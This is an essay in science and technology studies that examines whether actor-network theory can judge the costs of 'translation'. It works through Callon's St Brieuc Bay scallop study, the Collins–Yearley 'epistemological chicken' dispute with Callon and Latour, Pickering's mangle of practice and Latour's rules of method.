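# Limits of actor-network theory for judging the costs of translation

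## Translation, its costs and the charge against actor-network theory

Actor-network theory (ANT) is an approach in the social study of science and technology that explains how facts and machines become established by tracing the alliances of people and things that support them. The French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour and the British sociologist John Law started it in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and it has since spread through much of the social sciences. Latour has objected to every part of the name, including the hyphen. "Network" is probably the most misleading part. Latour (1999) explained that the word used to mean a series of transformations, but readers now take it to mean something that carries things unchanged.

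An older label for actor-network theory, the sociology of translation, describes it better. Translating a research agenda means restating one's aims so that others see them as serving their own interests, which changes the aims, the allies or both. Callon and Latour use the term more broadly. Their 1981 definition, quoted by Lezaun (2017) in *Actor-Network Theory*, covers "all the negotiations, intrigues, calculations, acts of persuasion and violence" by which one actor gains the authority to speak or act for another. They took the word from the philosopher Michel Serres, who held that any act of communication distorts a signal in passing it on.

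If that is right, winning an ally always changes at least one side. When a cause gains powerful allies, observers tend to ask whether the allies have made it better or worse. Critics charge that ANT can describe in great detail how allies are won but cannot answer that question. The standard case used to illustrate this charge is about scallops.

### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

During the 1970s the scallop stock at Brest, in Brittany, almost disappeared. Starfish, a run of hard winters and year-round dredging contributed. In St Brieuc Bay, further along the coast, the stock fell more slowly. Scallops there lose their coral (the orange roe) in spring and summer, and shoppers prefer scallops that have it, so the boats stayed in port for half the year.

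*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) opens at a conference in Brest in 1972, where the talk centred on what three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for marine research, had seen in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, and scallop larvae attached to them, out of reach of predators. Once the young shellfish were large enough, the growers sowed them on the sea bed and harvested them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether this would work in France. The St Brieuc scallop, *Pecten maximus*, is a different species from the Japanese one. Scientists had taken little interest in it, and the fishermen had only ever seen the adults that came up in their dredges.

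Callon worked from the project's articles, reports and minutes and from about twenty interviews. He divides what followed into four "moments", which overlap in practice.

*Problematisation* means defining other people's problems so that solving them requires one's own work. In their reports, the three researchers described fishermen who would ruin themselves if they kept fishing as they were, but who could see their long-term interest; colleagues who knew nothing about scallops but would want to learn; and scallops that would multiply if something sheltered them. On this description, everybody needed the answer to one question, whether *Pecten maximus* anchors itself as a larva. Callon calls this kind of bottleneck an obligatory passage point.

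In *interessement*, Callon's play on the Latin *inter-esse* (to be in between), the researchers put something between an ally and whoever else might claim it. For the larvae, this was a physical device, a towline carrying fine-netted bags that let water through and kept starfish and dredges away. For the fishermen's delegates, it was meetings and graphs of the collapsing stock. For the researchers' colleagues, it was conference papers in which the researchers repeated that the literature contained nothing on scallops.

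*Enrolment* means getting an ally to accept and play the role a translation assigns to it. The larvae took the most work to enrol. Four of the six towlines worked properly, but only until other things interfered. Larvae anchored best within five metres of the sea floor and in the innermost parts of the bay, where tidal currents are weakest. They developed more slowly on straw, broom and vegetable horsehair, which packed too tightly for water to circulate. Parasites tangled the lines, and the young scallops let go whenever anything moved or rubbed. The numbers never reached Japanese levels, but the colleagues accepted them as sufficient on condition that the three researchers acknowledged earlier work on the species. The fishermen's delegates consented in advance and without discussion.

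*Mobilisation* is getting a few to stand reliably for many. About a hundred larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates for the fishermen, and the people who came to the conference for the whole specialism. The same three researchers were at the end of each chain and had become the *spokespersons* for everyone involved. A spokesperson claims to say what a group of people or things wants or does. Callon takes the political sense of the word seriously and compares counting anchored larvae to counting ballots. In November 1974, at the oceanographic centre in Brest, the three could state with their colleagues' agreement that *Pecten maximus* anchors and that the fishermen wanted to restock the bay.

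Then the alliance broke down. The researchers put out their nets in the following years, but the collectors stayed empty. They blamed water temperature, currents, predators and disease. Meanwhile, the scallops from the first and only successful season were growing on the bottom of the bay, in a reserve behind a concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, when scallops sell for very high prices, a crowd of fishermen dredged them up, breaking the promise of restraint their delegates had made on their behalf. Colleagues, the laboratory director and the organisations funding the work grew sceptical. Callon's account ends with the three researchers altering the collectors and starting a large campaign to educate the fishermen.

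The unusual thing about the paper is that Callon tells both failures in the same words. He writes of the "silent mutinies of scallops and fishermen". For the parties to such a story he and Latour often use the term *actant*, borrowed from the semiotics of A. J. Greimas: anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens in an account. A starfish can be an actant, and so can a tidal current or a towline. Callon asks readers not to take this as a claim that scallops have motives. Their conduct may come from genes or from a divine plan for all he cares, since he is tracking only how the other parties define that conduct and rely on it. (The vocabulary provoked people all the same, and in 1992 it was at the centre of a quarrel with the British sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley.)

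Callon's abstract presents the project as a failed translation, but he also reports that ten years after the Brest conference there was certified knowledge about the scallops, a community of specialists, and an organised group of fishermen with privileges to defend. By 1984, according to one of his notes, each of these fishermen cleared roughly £25,000 a year for working five hours a week, half the year. Lezaun, retelling the study three decades later, treats it as the story of how a handful of biologists succeeded in bringing scallop harvesting to the Breton coast. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them depends on when one judges the outcome and whose aims one counts. The four moments of translation provide no criterion for deciding either.

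### What a translation can cost

The cost of a translation is what an agenda, its first supporters or outsiders lose when someone restates the agenda to win allies. There are at least three different losses of this kind, and one can occur without the others.

One cost of translation is that aims change. The three researchers in Callon's study at first presented themselves as basic scientists curious about a neglected species, who hoped that their results would also make the fishermen's lives easier. A few years later they were trying to change how the fishermen thought and whom they chose to represent them. Their plan also required the fishermen to shift their aim from this winter's catch to a larger one some years later. Callon regards such changes as normal. He thinks an ally already fits the role prepared for it only in extremely rare cases, so identities shift throughout the process.

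Another cost is that someone is left out or harmed. The ordinary fishermen had no part in the agreement their delegates gave. "To speak for others", Callon writes, "is to first silence those in whose name we speak." The claim that nobody knew anything about the scallop also erased the work of those who had studied it earlier, until a participant in the discussion objected that the animal's biology "was somewhat better known than you suggested". Callon lists the ways the researchers settled everyone's role, from physical violence against predators, such as the starfish they netted off, through seduction and transaction to consent without discussion. Most readers will feel that netting off a starfish and failing to consult a fisherman are different sorts of case, but Callon does not mark the difference in the list.

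Finally, translation made the researchers dependent on their allies. Interessement works by weakening an ally's ties to everyone else, but the researchers' whole programme also came to depend on the anchoring of one species and the word of a few delegates. When the larvae stopped anchoring and the delegates' word proved worthless, the funders had grounds to doubt the rest. Dependence is different from a change of aim, because a group can keep its founding statement word for word and still need somebody's permission to act on it.

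The word "cost" is admittedly slanted. An aim that shifts under pressure from an ally may be better than the original, and a scientist who depends on fishermen has a reason to listen to them. Showing that a translation had costs therefore doesn't show that it corrupted anything.

The AI safety field faces this question about itself. It consists of the researchers, funders, companies and public bodies working to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Its members have sought allies among AI developers, governments and universities, and they describe the work differently to each, for instance as product reliability to a company and as national security to a ministry. Callon's vocabulary describes this process well, but it may not help anyone judge whether the alliances have corrupted the agenda or improved it.

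### Two rules called symmetry

The case against ANT depends on the rules it sets for the analyst. The best known of these are called "symmetry", a name also used for an older, different rule.

The older rule comes from David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, who made it part of his "strong programme" in the 1970s. The rule, which we can call *symmetry about truth*, is that sociologists must explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. It is a founding principle of the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK), the British schools at Edinburgh and Bath that explain scientific belief by social as well as natural causes. Bloor was attacking the habit, still common, of explaining true beliefs by pointing to reality and false ones by pointing to some distorting social influence. *What has become of critique?*, a recent defence of critical sociology against Latour, quotes his description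 of this habit at length.

A historian of the nineteenth-century dispute over spontaneous generation would break Bloor's rule by attributing Louis Pasteur's position to his experiments and that of his opponent, Félix Pouchet, to stubbornness. The rule requires the same *types* of cause on both sides, so the historian should ask what each man observed, how he had trained and what he stood to gain. The causes of each type can still be quite different for the two men, and may include natural causes.

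*Generalised symmetry* is Callon and Latour's rule that the analyst must describe humans and nonhumans in the same vocabulary. Callon introduces it as an extension of Bloor's symmetry principle. He complains that for sociologists of science "Nature is uncertain but Society is not". They decline to say which side in a physics dispute is right, then explain the outcome by classes, interests or norms, as if sociologists agreed about those. Callon points out that arguments about class and interest are as interminable as any in physics. He concludes that the analyst should treat both nature and society as uncertain and use the same language for both. Any vocabulary that covers both will do. Callon chose the vocabulary of translation, and says the resulting story is neither more nor less valid than any other.

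Readers often took him and Latour to be treating people and objects as equivalent. In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) heatedly denies this. He writes that symmetry means only that the analyst does not assume in advance a division between intentional human action and a material world of causes. He adds that he had mostly given up the word because readers took it to mean that they should study nature and society side by side as two blocks, when he wanted to get rid of both.

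Neither rule implies the other. A sociologist of the Edinburgh school can explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause while treating only people as actors. Someone else could describe larvae and fishermen in one vocabulary and still say that the belief in anchoring was true. Collins and Yearley went further and argued that the two rules conflict, because treating true and false beliefs alike "requires a human-centered universe" (quoted in Lezaun).

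Bloor and Callon both offer their rules as rules of method, which restrict what an analyst may use while building an explanation. A judge can similarly tell a jury to disregard a defendant's past without denying that the defendant has one. Bloor's rule does not imply that true beliefs are no better than false ones, and Callon's does not imply that a scallop matters as much as a fisherman.

But Callon does not always stay within that limit. He writes that social and natural "reality" is a result of the negotiation over who represents whom, and that whether the larvae anchor "may only be determined at the end of the course" the researchers followed. The first claim looks like a thesis about what reality is, although the second could still be advice about the order in which to tell a story. Much of the later argument over ANT is between readers who focus on one kind of sentence and defenders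 who point to the other.

### The charge as an argument

The complaint that ANT cannot tell a corrupted agenda from an improved one can be set out like this:

1. A verdict on a translation needs a standard of success that does not depend on who prevailed.
2. It needs a baseline, that is, an earlier or hypothetical state of the agenda against which a change counts as loss or gain.
3. It needs an account of who can be wronged.
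4. ANT's rules forbid the analyst to supply any of these.

Therefore ANT alone gives no verdict on whether a translation corrupted an agenda or improved it.

The scallop study shows why the first three premises are plausible. If success simply means prevailing, the researchers were right about anchoring in November 1974, when their colleagues agreed with them, and wrong a few seasons later, although nobody would say that the biology of the species had changed in between. Callon quotes the Italian pun that makes every translator a traitor, and Law later emphasized the same idea, but a translation can only betray something that existed beforehand. To use that as a baseline, we have to say whether the original project was to learn about a mollusc or to refill a bay. The third premise lets us say that the raid on the reserve, or the agreement that bypassed the fishermen, injured somebody, while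 the exclusion of starfish was only equipment working as intended.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which critics have defended in various forms for some time. *What has become of critique?* faults Latour and his colleagues for giving up critique too hastily in favour of value-neutral description. The main worry is that sociologists who follow them will be unable to interrogate the centres of social power. *The Politics of Symmetry*, a book chapter on the methods of science studies, finds a "systematic normative deficit" in the whole family of approaches, including SSK, and attributes it to their preference for detached redescription. Both complaints are broader than the numbered argument, which leaves open whether detachment is a fault and concludes only that the verdict has to come from somewhere else.

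Callon's text is less sweeping than its reputation, and its opening rule may not forbid what premise 4 says it forbids. At the start of the paper, the observer "refrains from judging the way in which the actors analyze the society" around them. This rules out correcting the actors' sociology, but not obviously judging what they do to one another. By the end of the paper the rule is broader, and Callon reports that he judged none of the positions the actors took and never presented the researchers' belief in anchoring, or in a united body of fishermen, as an illusion or an error. That seems to exclude an independent standard of success, at least while the description lasts.

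Under the rule that bears on baselines, the observer must not fix an actor's identity "if this identity is still being negotiated". An analyst might reasonably take this as permission to fix it once the dispute is over. But Callon also holds that the parties can reopen any settlement at any moment, so it is hard to say when a dispute is over.

Generalised symmetry poses a problem for the third premise. It restricts the analyst's vocabulary but does not settle questions of moral standing. An analyst who follows it does not deny that fishermen can be wronged and towlines cannot, but only gives up, while describing them, the words that would mark the difference. Callon himself does not fully follow this rule. He describes the fishermen as a "horde" who "shamelessly" empty the reserve, and uses no comparable language for the larvae. He may be reporting the researchers' view without saying so,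 or he may have let a judgement slip in, but neither reading entitles the analyst to judge.

Latour briefly answers the accusation of indifference to morality in a footnote to *Reassembling the Social*. He writes that there are good deontological reasons (reasons of duty) for analysts to have at least as much freedom of movement as the people they study. This argument has some force. A sociologist who decides in advance what the fishermen's real interests are does them a disservice, and restraint can be a way of respecting them. But the argument only justifies listening before judging, and gives no guidance on how to judge afterwards.

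Premise 4 may also be out of date. Callon set out his rules in 1986, and according to Lezaun the theory has since moved towards open value judgements about what a good society would look like. If later work in the tradition supplies its own standards, the premise holds for the scallop paper but not for ANT as a whole.

Even against the 1986 rules, the charge depends heavily on the word "alone" in its conclusion. If the rules are only rules of method, an analyst can consistently follow them while describing an alliance, then set them aside and bring in a standard, a baseline and a view about victims from ethics or from the science concerned. If Callon meant that negotiation settles what is real, the analyst has much less room to do this, because a standard brought in from outside would be one more move in the negotiation.

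## The "epistemological chicken" dispute of 1992

Judging whether the scallop project went well or badly requires facts about scallops. The British sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley argued in *Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992) that ANT gives the analyst no legitimate way to get those facts. Their chapter appeared in *Science as Practice and Culture* (Pickering, 1992), a collection about the day-to-day work of science.

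Pickering kept the second half of the book for arguments, and this one fills nearly ninety pages. Steve Woolgar replied first, then Callon and Latour, and Collins and Yearley closed with a rejoinder. The five agreed on much. All of them rejected the idea that scientists read facts directly from nature, and Woolgar and Latour had together written *Laboratory Life*, an early study of work in a Californian laboratory.

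### A game of nerve

Collins and Yearley named their paper after chicken, the game in which children run across a road in front of oncoming cars. The last to run wins, and anyone who goes early is a coward. Collins and Yearley thought that sociologists of science had been competing in a similar way over how much they could doubt, with each new school showing its nerve by giving up something the previous one had taken for granted.

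Sociologists in SSK started by refusing to explain scientific beliefs by their truth. Discourse analysts then pointed out that much of SSK's evidence was what scientists said in interviews, that scientists say different things on different occasions, and that sociologists should not treat any of it as a record of what happened. The reflexivists, including Woolgar, applied the same doubt to sociologists' own writing. Some of them wrote papers as plays or dialogues to remind readers that somebody had composed the text. By the time Callon and Latour declined to assume a difference between people and things, the field had already given up most of its other assumptions.

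Collins and Yearley objected that this game has no natural end and studies of science do not improve as the doubt gets deeper. They wanted sociologists to be able to switch their doubt on and off. A physicist should take nature for granted, because that is how physics gets done, and a sociologist studying the physicist should take the social world for granted for the same reason. In *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, Tetsuji Iseda calls Collins a "sociological foundationalist" based on these pages, which seems fair.

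The comparison with chicken is a weak argument against ANT because it concerns why people adopt a view, and a view adopted on a dare can still be correct. It also applies to Collins and Yearley themselves. Collins had earlier told sociologists to treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it" (quoted by Iseda), which many philosophers thought at least as reckless as anything Callon wrote about scallops. The comparison does put pressure on everyone to justify stopping where they do. Collins and Yearley's own reason was mostly practical, but they had a second argument that does not depend on anyone's motives.

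### The credentials dilemma

ANT accounts contain sentences in which a thing affects the outcome, such as "the larvae did not anchor". Collins and Yearley saw only two ways the analyst could know that such a sentence is true.

The analyst may get an account of the larvae from the scientists, in the form of a report, a graph or an interview. People made all of these, and the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK) already explained how people come to produce and believe such things. The larvae themselves play no part in that explanation.

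The analyst may instead be saying what the larvae really did. Finding that out takes marine biology, and readers have no reason to prefer a sociologist's opinion about larvae to a marine biologist's, so the analyst must either qualify as a marine biologist or defer to one. Collins and Yearley wrote, as quoted by Lezaun, that an account of this kind "must rest on routine methods of scientific research" for its evidence about nonhumans. Sociologists had learned from SSK to study scientists' authority without deferring to it. Collins and Yearley thought that Callon and Latour appeared more radical than anyone but had handed that authority back to scientists.

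When Callon wrote his scallop study, for example, nearly everything he knew about *Pecten maximus* came from the three researchers and their colleagues. Collins and Yearley asked whether he was an authority on scallops himself or was passing on what the scientists thought.

The question is more awkward for some parts of the paper than for others. When Callon describes how colleagues came to accept a modest number of larvae as enough, he is writing about negotiation among people, and a sociologist from Bath could have written those pages. For the later seasons, he has the empty collectors and the researchers' list of possible causes. The larvae may have behaved differently, the first result may have been a fluke, or somebody may have hung the nets badly. Only a biologist could determine which explanation is right, and Callon's remark about mutinous scallops does not address this problem.

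Their other target was an essay that Latour published in 1988, under the name "Jim Johnson", about the hydraulic arm that shuts a door behind people. He proposed finding out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without a door, they would have to knock a hole in the wall and rebuild it every time somebody came in. With a door on hinges, they only have to push, but they forget to shut it. The owner can hire a porter, who may get bored or wander off, or fit a strong spring, which slams the door in people's faces. The hydraulic closer takes energy from each person who pushes the door open and releases it slowly to shut the door. Small children and frail people may not be able to push hard enough, and Latour says that the closer discriminates against them.

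Latour needs no special credentials to write about the door closer, since everyone has used a door. The dilemma still applies in a milder form, because what he knows about the closer is either common knowledge or something an engineer could have told him. His method also relies on imagining what would happen without the closer. The owner might hire a porter, but the people inside might instead put on jumpers or leave the door open from May to September. How much work the closer does depends on which of these the analyst imagines, and Latour gives no rule for choosing.

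Collins and Yearley concluded that ANT yields "a prosaic view of science and technology", another phrase that Lezaun quotes. Without its special vocabulary, the scallop study is a story of researchers who tried a Japanese technique that worked once and then stopped working, and of fishermen who poached the surviving scallops. This is a decent short history of a project, but a historian could have written it without the concept of symmetry. SSK aims to also explain how a disputable result came to look indisputable. An analyst who accepts the successful scientists' descriptions of things will tend to miss that.

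Latour's book on Louis Pasteur supports this charge better than the scallop study does. For *The Pasteurization of France*, published in French in 1984, he read texts from three scientific journals between 1870 and 1919 and noted which entities the writers mentioned and how they connected them. He meant to shift credit from Pasteur to the hygienists, farmers, army doctors, statisticians and microbes that had made his success possible. The historian Simon Schaffer, reviewing the book in 1991, thought Latour had done the reverse and restored Pasteur "to the status of a miracle-worker". According to Schaffer, Latour systematically played down experimental work. Experiments in the book are mostly contests in which Pasteur wins over his microbes. Lezaun adds that the classic ANT studies largely neglect how ambiguous an experimental result can be and how hard it is to tell whether someone has repeated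 an experiment. Pasteur's opponents gave different accounts of the same flasks, so an analyst who relies on Pasteur's description of what the microbes did is taking his side.

The same complaint came up again when Callon turned to markets in the 1990s. The anthropologist Daniel Miller objected that Callon's theory was mostly a defence of the economists' view of the world. Lezaun notes that this resembles what SSK scholars had said about ANT and science, and adds that work on markets in this tradition can slide into a convoluted acceptance of what economists claim. This suggests that the problem extends beyond the scallop study. An analyst who follows the actors without an independent source of information about what they are dealing with is likely to end up with the most articulate actors' version of it.

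However, the dilemma is less damaging than it first appears, partly for reasons given by Collins, who helped pose it. The dilemma treats reliance on scientists as a defeat, but Collins (2014) argues in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* that scientists themselves know nearly all their science from hearsay. They learn it from lectures, print and colleagues, and even what they witness directly depends on trust in meters, materials and computers. If so, a sociologist who takes a biologist's word about larvae is doing what other biologists do most of the time.

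Collins also imagines an analyst who waits until scientists almost all agree and then uses their agreement as a proxy for the truth. Collins writes that he would not learn much from such a study, but that he doesn't know how to argue against it except by calling it unproductive. This concedes quite a lot, because it means that deferring to scientists on settled questions makes for dull sociology but isn't a mistake. The dilemma remains where scientists still disagree, because any account of the disputed object that the analyst borrows will be one side's account.

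### Callon and Latour's reply

In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (1992), Latour and Callon take Collins and Yearley to be accusing them of bringing back naturalism, the view that nature by itself explains what scientists believe, and technical determinism, the view that machines by themselves shape society. They answer that their own programme is the only way out of a quandary that Collins and Yearley have created for themselves. Their case can be summarised as four mistakes they see in the critique.

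According to Latour and Callon, Collins and Yearley's most basic assumption is that every explanation falls on a single line between nature and society. Traditional philosophers of science explain a belief from the nature end, and the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK) explains it from the society end. On this line, anybody who gives things a larger part than SSK does must be moving back towards nature, so Collins and Yearley were almost bound to read actor-network theory (ANT) as a retreat. Latour and Callon add a second axis, which shows how far a state of affairs has stabilised. While a matter is unsettled, nobody can say which parts of it are natural and which are social. As it settles, a fact about nature and an arrangement among people take shape together.

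The scallop story fits this diagram well. At the start, no one knew whether the larvae anchored or whether there was a body of fishermen who wanted to restock the bay. By November 1974 both seemed established, but within a few years both had failed. If nature and society are both results of the process, the analyst cannot use either as its cause. This is why Callon and Latour wrote, in a sentence Lezaun quotes from their reply, "We have never been interested in giving a social explanation of anything". They wanted to explain society, and they counted things, facts and artefacts among its main components.

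This refutes the accusation that ANT is simply old-fashioned realism, but it does not resolve the dilemma. A statement about what the larvae did needs a source whether or not the matter is settled, and moving up or down the second axis does not provide one.

Latour and Callon also repeat Callon's 1986 complaint that sociologists doubt nature but not society. Their critics had made this complaint easier to press by stating openly that they preferred to take the social world at face value.

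Collins later defended that preference by suggesting that if people apprehend anything directly, it is what living in their own society is like. He gives an example from a lunch at a gravitational-wave observatory in Louisiana, where the project director teased him that his method amounted to asking a few people what they thought. Collins had never used a bus in Louisiana, but he replied that he would bet he could not board one in Baton Rouge and buy two tickets, one to keep the next seat free. He said they were both surer of that than the director would be of the first gravitational wave.

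Most people would take Collins's side of the bet, which concerns a rule that nearly every member of a society has picked up. Sociologists of science, however, usually need to know things that members disagree about or get wrong. The delegates in St Brieuc Bay had lived among the fishermen far longer than any sociologist, and they were still wrong about what the fishermen would do at Christmas. On this point Latour and Callon have the better argument, at least when the question is what a group wants.

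Callon and Latour also think it is a mistake to read the vocabulary they use for both people and things as a theory of minds. They repeat that it does not attribute intentions to things, and add that it does not reduce people to mechanisms.

Their example is the speed bump, which the British call a sleeping policeman. A town that wants drivers to slow down near a school can put up a sign, which appeals to their conscience, or post an officer, who threatens them with a fine. It can also lay a ridge of concrete across the road, and drivers will slow down to save their suspension. Someone who insists on sorting causes into natural and social ones has trouble classifying the bump, because either label leaves out part of the explanation. The bump is there because a council wanted to enforce a rule, but it works by jolting cars, so it also slows down drivers who have never heard of the rule.

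The speed bump is the best part of the reply because it shows how a task can pass from a person to an object and change on the way, which ordinary sociological accounts of norms and interests tend to miss. But it helps least on the point Collins and Yearley pressed hardest, because nobody disputes how a speed bump works. The analyst can rely on common knowledge about concrete without taking sides, which isn't possible with larvae or microbes.

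The disclaimer about intentions also creates a problem. If calling the larvae allies or mutineers is a claim about larvae, it needs evidence, and the question of credentials returns. If it adds nothing to what the biologists reported, Collins and Yearley were right that ANT tells a familiar story in new words. Latour and Callon can reply that new words may help people notice things, as they do with the speed bump. That claim is reasonable, but more modest than the tone of their chapter.

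The last of the four mistakes concerns scientists. Collins and Yearley recommend naive realism to them, and write as if giving things a role meant deferring to a profession whose members all agree. Latour and Callon say that working scientists spend much of their time unsure what they are studying, and that they argue over it. A thing under investigation usually has several would-be spokespersons who contradict one another, so an analyst without credentials in biology can still record who spoke for the larvae, what they relied on and who objected. Such a record can preserve minority views that the official history of the subject will later omit.

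All of that is true and describes good practice. But it also comes close to accepting one half of the dilemma, because an analyst who records what rival spokespersons say about larvae is reporting human accounts, as SSK does. Callon also does not do much of this in the scallop paper. He includes the colleague who pointed out that earlier work on the species existed, but for the years of failure he relies on the three researchers' own explanations and names nobody with a rival one.

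Collins followed his own rule in his best-known study, which concerns Joseph Weber, a physicist who built a gravitational-wave detector in the late 1960s and reported in 1969 that it had detected waves. Others could not repeat the result, and by 1975 physicists agreed that Weber's experiment had been flawed. Collins argued that the failures could not settle the matter on their own, because physicists must know whether there are waves to detect before they can tell whether a detector works, and they need a working detector to find out. He called this circle the experimenter's regress. From interviews, he concluded that physicists had broken out of it with the help of other considerations, including their faith in a colleague's honesty, the size of a laboratory and even nationality.

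Iseda reports the 1994 answer of Allan Franklin, a critic of the study. Weber had blamed the others' failures on their using a different algorithm to pick out signals, but some groups had tried his kind of algorithm and still found nothing. Weber had also admitted an error in his data analysis. Franklin thought this made it reasonable to reject the result, even if no formal rule required it. Collins replied that he had never called the physicists unreasonable, and that "'reasonableness' is a social category; it is not drawn from physics."

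The behaviour of the apparatus matters to both men, and both know about it from physicists. Franklin treats it as a good reason for the outcome, while Collins seeks to explain why the physicists accepted it as a good reason. The gap between Bath and Paris looks similar. Both sides have access to larvae or waves only through the people who study them, and they disagree about what to write afterwards. Collins's rule prevents the analyst from quietly adopting the winner's account. But under this rule the analyst must also write as if the machine had made no difference, which is hard to believe when the dispute was about a machine.

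### Woolgar's reply and the rejoinder

In "Some Remarks about Positionism", Woolgar objected that the game of chicken only makes sense if every school stands somewhere along the same road, so that a spectator can see who has gone furthest. He did not regard reflexivity as a position on such a road. For him it meant continuing to examine how authors, including sociologists, make their descriptions convincing, and he saw no level of scepticism at which that examination ought to stop.

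He is right that Collins and Yearley partly constructed the road they describe. Discourse analysts had a specific worry about interview evidence, and someone else's later, stranger worry doesn't make it less serious. But his reply doesn't resolve the credentials dilemma. It also doesn't help a reader who needs an answer about a particular case, because showing how an author made a description persuasive does not tell us whether to accept it.

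In their rejoinder, *Journey into space* (Collins and Yearley, 1992), the critics stood by their original chapter. Neither side persuaded the other, and Collins was still arguing the point eighteen years later. In *Humans not Instruments* (Collins, 2010), he rejects the idea that instruments are equal partners with people in producing scientific knowledge. He starts from the philosophical "extended mind" thesis, which holds that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of someone's thinking. He describes this thesis as an individualistic version of ANT. He argues that people and instruments are not equal even in actions as simple as doing a calculation or accepting an instrument's reading. In his view, only humans belong to language communities, and these communities are where people make knowledge.

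The argument from language is better than the credentials dilemma, which restricts what a sociologist may claim to know. It would hold even for a sociologist with a doctorate in marine biology, because its premise is that larvae and thermometers cannot accept or reject a result. (The premise that only humans belong to language communities was easier to accept in 2010 than it is now that AI models hold conversations.) But the argument proves less than Collins needs against ANT. Something can affect what people come to know without knowing anything itself, as an empty net does, and Callon's definition of the scallops' part in the story requires only that.

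### Pickering's way out

Pickering, who had edited the exchange, proposed his own solution in a 1993 article, "The Mangle of Practice". He accepted that Collins and Yearley had found a real difficulty, but thought it came from looking at research after it was over. The choice between reporting what the scientists say and replacing them assumes that somebody already knows what the thing does, but while research is under way nobody knows, including the scientists.

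So the analyst should follow the work as it unfolds. Scientists build something with a goal in mind and see what happens. Often they do not get what they wanted, which Pickering calls resistance. They then change the apparatus, the goal, their theory or the way they organise the work, which he calls accommodation, and try again. They learn what a machine or a material can do through these rounds, and the analyst learns it at the same time.

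Pickering's main example is the bubble chamber, which the physicist Donald Glaser developed in the early 1950s. A charged particle passing through a liquid on the verge of boiling leaves a trail of bubbles that a camera can record. Glaser wanted to use this to study rare particles in cosmic rays, partly because one person could still do that kind of physics on a small scale. He could not get the chamber to respond in time to cosmic rays, which arrive unpredictably. It worked well with particle accelerators, where physicists know when the beam is coming. Glaser moved to accelerators and, with them, into the large collaborations he had hoped to avoid. His instrument, scientific aim and working life all changed together, in a way he could not have predicted at the start.

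Pickering keeps more of the ordinary difference between people and things than Callon and Latour do. Glaser, unlike the liquid, had plans. Pickering treats human and material agency as entangled in practice but not interchangeable, so he avoids the trouble that ANT's vocabulary causes.

This approach works well on the empty collectors. In 1972 no one knew whether *Pecten maximus* anchored, and the researchers were surprised when the later collections failed. An analyst with no training in marine biology can report that the researchers expected larvae and found none, without claiming to know why. The scallops' effect on the story is then more than the researchers' invention.

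Pickering's approach works less well when scientists disagree over whether anything resisted. An analyst writing about Weber's case as it unfolded in 1972 would have found two accounts of what the apparatus was doing. Weber's critics had found no such signals with their own detectors and concluded that his were not gravitational waves. Weber concluded that they had built or used their detectors differently. The analyst would have had to report both accounts or choose one, which is the credentials dilemma again. Pickering has made real progress by showing that the dilemma does not arise everywhere, and analysts can say a good deal about failures that everyone concerned admits. But in the disputes that SSK most liked to study, they are not much better off than before.

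### Explaining a change and judging it

The dispute was over how to explain science, and specifically what an analyst may include in an account of how people came to hold a belief or rely on a machine. Collins and Yearley defended their side's neutrality about truth as firmly as Callon and Latour defended theirs about people and things, so a win for either side would not have produced a verdict on the scallop project.

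The examples used in the dispute raise a question that the participants left alone, which is whether a translation's gains outweigh its losses. When a town replaces a sign with a speed bump, more drivers slow down, but they no longer do so for the sake of the children. The bump also slows ambulances. One could call this an improvement, since fewer children get hurt, or a loss, since drivers now obey for a worse reason. Glaser's bubble chamber was a success, but he lost the kind of physics he had built it for. Latour and Callon's second axis can show how stable each arrangement became, and Pickering's rounds of resistance and accommodation show how Glaser reached that result. Neither includes a way to weigh what he gained against what he gave up. SSK scholars could study how physicists came to regard the bubble chamber as a success, but would not ask whether that judgment was right.

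The credentials dilemma matters less to someone who wants to judge a translation than to someone who wants to explain one. A sociologist who defers to marine biologists about larvae may give up the independence that made the study worth doing. A person deciding whether the project was worthwhile has no such reason to avoid asking a biologist whether the stock recovered. If the experts disagree, however, that person has to say whom to believe and why, which both schools' rules bar analysts from doing. Even if the experts agree, they can only answer the part about scallops. They can't settle whether a larger stock would justify an agreement that most of the fishermen never made, and nobody in the 1992 exchange proposed a way to answer that question.

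## Neutrality about truth: prevailing and being right

The first premise of the charge against ANT is that judging a translation requires a standard of success that does not depend on who prevailed. But in the 1980s Latour argued that nobody has such a standard while scientists still disagree.

### Latour's third rule of method

Latour's *Science in Action* (1987) gives rules for studying research, and the third concerns what an analyst may say about why a scientific controversy ended. One of his cases is the search for the substance in the brain that makes the body release growth hormone. The endocrinologists Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally each published an amino-acid sequence for it, and each maintained that his was the molecule's actual sequence. Their colleagues eventually accepted Guillemin's and decided that Schally's was an artefact.

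Latour rules out explaining Guillemin's win by saying that nature was on his side. During the dispute, Guillemin and his opponent both claimed nature as an ally, and the only way to check was to do more experiments, which the other side could also dispute. Endocrinologists agreed on a picture of the hormone only after the dispute ended. Latour writes that "the settlement of a controversy is the cause of Nature's representation", so an analyst cannot use that picture to explain the settlement. He compares nature to Queen Elizabeth II, who read out the winning party's speech with the same conviction whichever party had won the election.

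Latour concludes slightly more from the argument than it proves. The settlement produced a representation, and a representation can't cause the events that led to it. But the hormone had its sequence all along, and that may be one reason why one set of experiments held up and the other did not. The argument therefore shows that nobody can cite the answer as evidence while it is in dispute, but it leaves open whether the sequence itself affected the outcome.

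The rule is sensible advice for historians. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which other physicists slowly came to regard as an artefact. A historian who writes that Blondlot failed because there were no N-rays has not explained how people in Paris, London and the United States reached that conclusion. They could not consult today's physics, which exists partly because they settled questions like this one.

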